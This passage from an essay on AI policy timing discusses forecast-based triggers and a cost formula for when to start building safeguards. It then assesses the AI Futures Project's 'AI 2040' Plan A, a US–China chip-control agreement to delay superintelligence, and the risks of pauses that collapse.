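Some preparations are useful whenever advanced AI arrives. Sarma and colleagues' examples include technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums where countries can coordinate. The case for other policies depends on when it arrives. Strict safety rules in the near term make sense only if powerful AI is coming soon, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if there will be time to react. Even then, governments would have to prepare unemployment insurance and retraining in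 advance, because new programmes take years to set up.

They also recommend choosing observable triggers for reconsidering a plan. Their examples are AI that can complete multiweek software projects on its own and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. But they warn against tying an automatic response to a trigger. AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable without much change in policy, and it's hard to choose the right response before knowing the circumstances.

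This is sensible, but officials can easily ignore a trigger that requires them only to reconsider. A government could instead promise to publish a decision, with reasons, within 30 days of reaching a trigger. It could still do nothing, but it would have to defend that choice.

A trigger also has to come early enough. Suppose we will need a safeguard once AI can do software tasks that take a person a year (about 2,000 hours), and the trigger is AI being able to do tasks that take two weeks (80 hours). The time horizon has to double 4.6 times between the two. If each doubling takes seven months, the trigger gives 32 months' warning. If each takes four months, it gives less than 19 months, which is too short for a safeguard that takes two years to build.

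### When to start

For some safeguards we can work out how early to start. Let $e$ be the yearly cost of having the safeguard before we need it, $l$ the yearly cost of needing it before it's ready, and $F(t)$ the probability that the dangerous AI has arrived by date $t$. If we plan to finish slightly later, we save money if the AI hasn't arrived by then and suffer more damage if it has. The best date to be ready, $r$, is the one at which these balance:

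$$e\,(1-F(r)) = l\,F(r), \quad\text{so}\quad F(r) = \frac{e}{e+l}.$$

Suppose an idle safeguard costs $20 million a year to maintain, and each year without it after the AI arrives causes $180 million of damage. Then $F(r)$ is 20/(20 + 180), or 10%, and we should be ready by the date when there is a 10% chance that the AI has already arrived. If the two costs were equal, we should be ready by the median date.

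The table applies this to the August forecasts for AC, assuming that the safeguard takes two years to build and that we need it when AC arrives:

| Forecaster | 10% chance of AC by | 50% chance of AC by | When to start if being late costs nine times as much | When to start if the costs are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | January 2025 | November 2025 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2025 | January 2027 |
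| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | June 2025 | January 2028 |

If starting late is nine times as bad as starting early, all three forecasts imply that we should have started in 2025, so the only sensible choice now is to start immediately. This holds even though the forecasters' medians are more than two years apart. If starting late and starting early are equally bad, Kokotajlo's forecast still implies that we are late, while Lifland's implies that we should wait another year.

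Whether AC arrives in 2027 or 2030 makes a large difference for this safeguard, although Sarma and colleagues describe the same gap for AGI as "a distinction of limited operational consequence". If we start in January 2027, the safeguard will be ready in January 2029. If AC arrives in November 2027, we will be 14 months late and suffer $210 million of damage. If AC arrives in January 2030, we will be a year early and will have wasted $20 million.

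Estimating the harm is the hard part. Sarma and colleagues warn that the harm from acting too early is easy to overlook because it is spread thinly across many people. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups, delay useful applications of AI, and discourage research whose absence nobody will notice. People can also justify almost any spending on safety by pointing to a possible catastrophe. Including these harms raises $e$, so two people who agree on every date may still disagree about when to act.

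### A scenario meant to be chosen

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a detailed plan written as a scenario. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this course of action Plan A.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the agreement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down the existing ones. The authors think inspectors could find 98.5% of these. The countries move the chips to data centres that both sides can inspect, then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities step by step. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts and use it to work out how to make superintelligence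 safe.

Whether superintelligence arrives in 2040 is a poor test of Plan A. Its authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at only 5–20%, according to an interview with Kokotajlo on the *80,000 Hours Podcast* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). If governments do nothing and superintelligence arrives in 2031, the story will look very wrong, but they thought it 80–95% likely that governments wouldn't follow it, and their forecast of 2030 without an agreement will be off by only a year. If countries do sign an agreement, the 2030 forecast no longer applies, and we may never learn how much time the agreement gained.

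Plan A would succeed if governments adopted it and solved the safety problem before lifting the limit. Missing the date wouldn't be a failure, because the plan allows the pause to continue until the problem is solved. Chipmakers tried to beat the dates in their roadmap, but Plan A is meant to prevent anyone from reaching superintelligence ahead of schedule.

Even a catastrophe wouldn't prove that adopting Plan A was a mistake. Kokotajlo puts the chance of one under the plan at about 15%, and thinks the alternatives are worse. Testing parts of the plan beforehand would be more useful than judging it by its outcome. For example, the two governments could hide a few thousand chips as an exercise and see whether inspectors find 98.5% of them.

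Alexander suggests a lower standard for success. He says Plan A is supposed to be a floor, so that voters can ask whether a politician's alternative leads anywhere better. By that standard, Plan A would have succeeded if it led someone to write a better plan that governments followed. He also says the plan is unnecessary, and he is "wrong about everything", if AI is going to produce only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s.

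The weakest part of the scenario is its politics. By design, the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries behave realistically. One reader of the announcement objected that the scenario leaves out the possibility of the American government simply taking over the AI companies. A commenter in *AI 2040 Plan A thread* doubted that the scenario would persuade politicians, because parts of it are too strange. The scenario can show that a wise government would have good options, but it provides little evidence that a real government would take them.

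The published odds may affect the outcome too. If each government thinks there is only a 5% chance that the other will sign, neither has much reason to prepare. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

### Does a strong policy need a date?

Some campaigners for a pause think people spend far too much time on timelines. They argue that the risk from AI has been unacceptable for years, and that a pause is the right policy whether AGI is two years away or ten. They also say that a plan that has to change with every new forecast is too fragile to be worth pursuing.

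The safeguard formula partly supports them. If being late is 99 times as bad as being early, we should be ready by the date when there is a 1% chance that the danger has already arrived. Nearly everyone who takes AGI seriously would put that date in the past or very near future, so they could act without first agreeing on a median.

But a pause sacrifices much more than an unused safeguard does, and it may not last. Alexander points out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. He also cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that a country hiding 1.5% of its chips could develop dangerous AI after somewhat more than a decade. Eventually, training such a system might take so little hardware that nobody could police it. If a pause can last only ten or twenty years, starting it long before AI becomes dangerous could waste some of that time.

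A pause that collapses could make the danger worse. Kokotajlo warns that chips would keep accumulating during a pause, so countries that resumed the race might have 10 or 100 times as much compute as when they stopped. Plan A therefore requires countries to destroy any data centres built after the agreement if it breaks down. A forecast of AGI "given a pause" should specify how long the pause lasts and what happens to the chips.

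Dates matter for smaller decisions too. Suppose a safety project takes five years and will be worthless if AGI arrives first. If the chance of that is 20%, the project keeps 80% of its expected value and is probably still better than a one-year project worth half as much. If the chance is 70%, it keeps only 30%, and the shorter project is probably better.

Plan A itself depends on a date. In July, Kokotajlo and Rodriguez discussed an American president choosing it in 2028 or 2029. Alexander says the equipment for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to prepare. Kokotajlo expects the first devices to cost less than $10 billion, which is little compared with what companies spend on data centres. There is therefore a good case for building them before anyone signs an agreement.

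If work on new equipment for checking a pause started in January 2027, it would be ready between January 2028 and January 2029. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027. They want the whole industry to pause first and an international agreement to follow. Companies and governments would have to check the industry pause without the new equipment for at least the first year.
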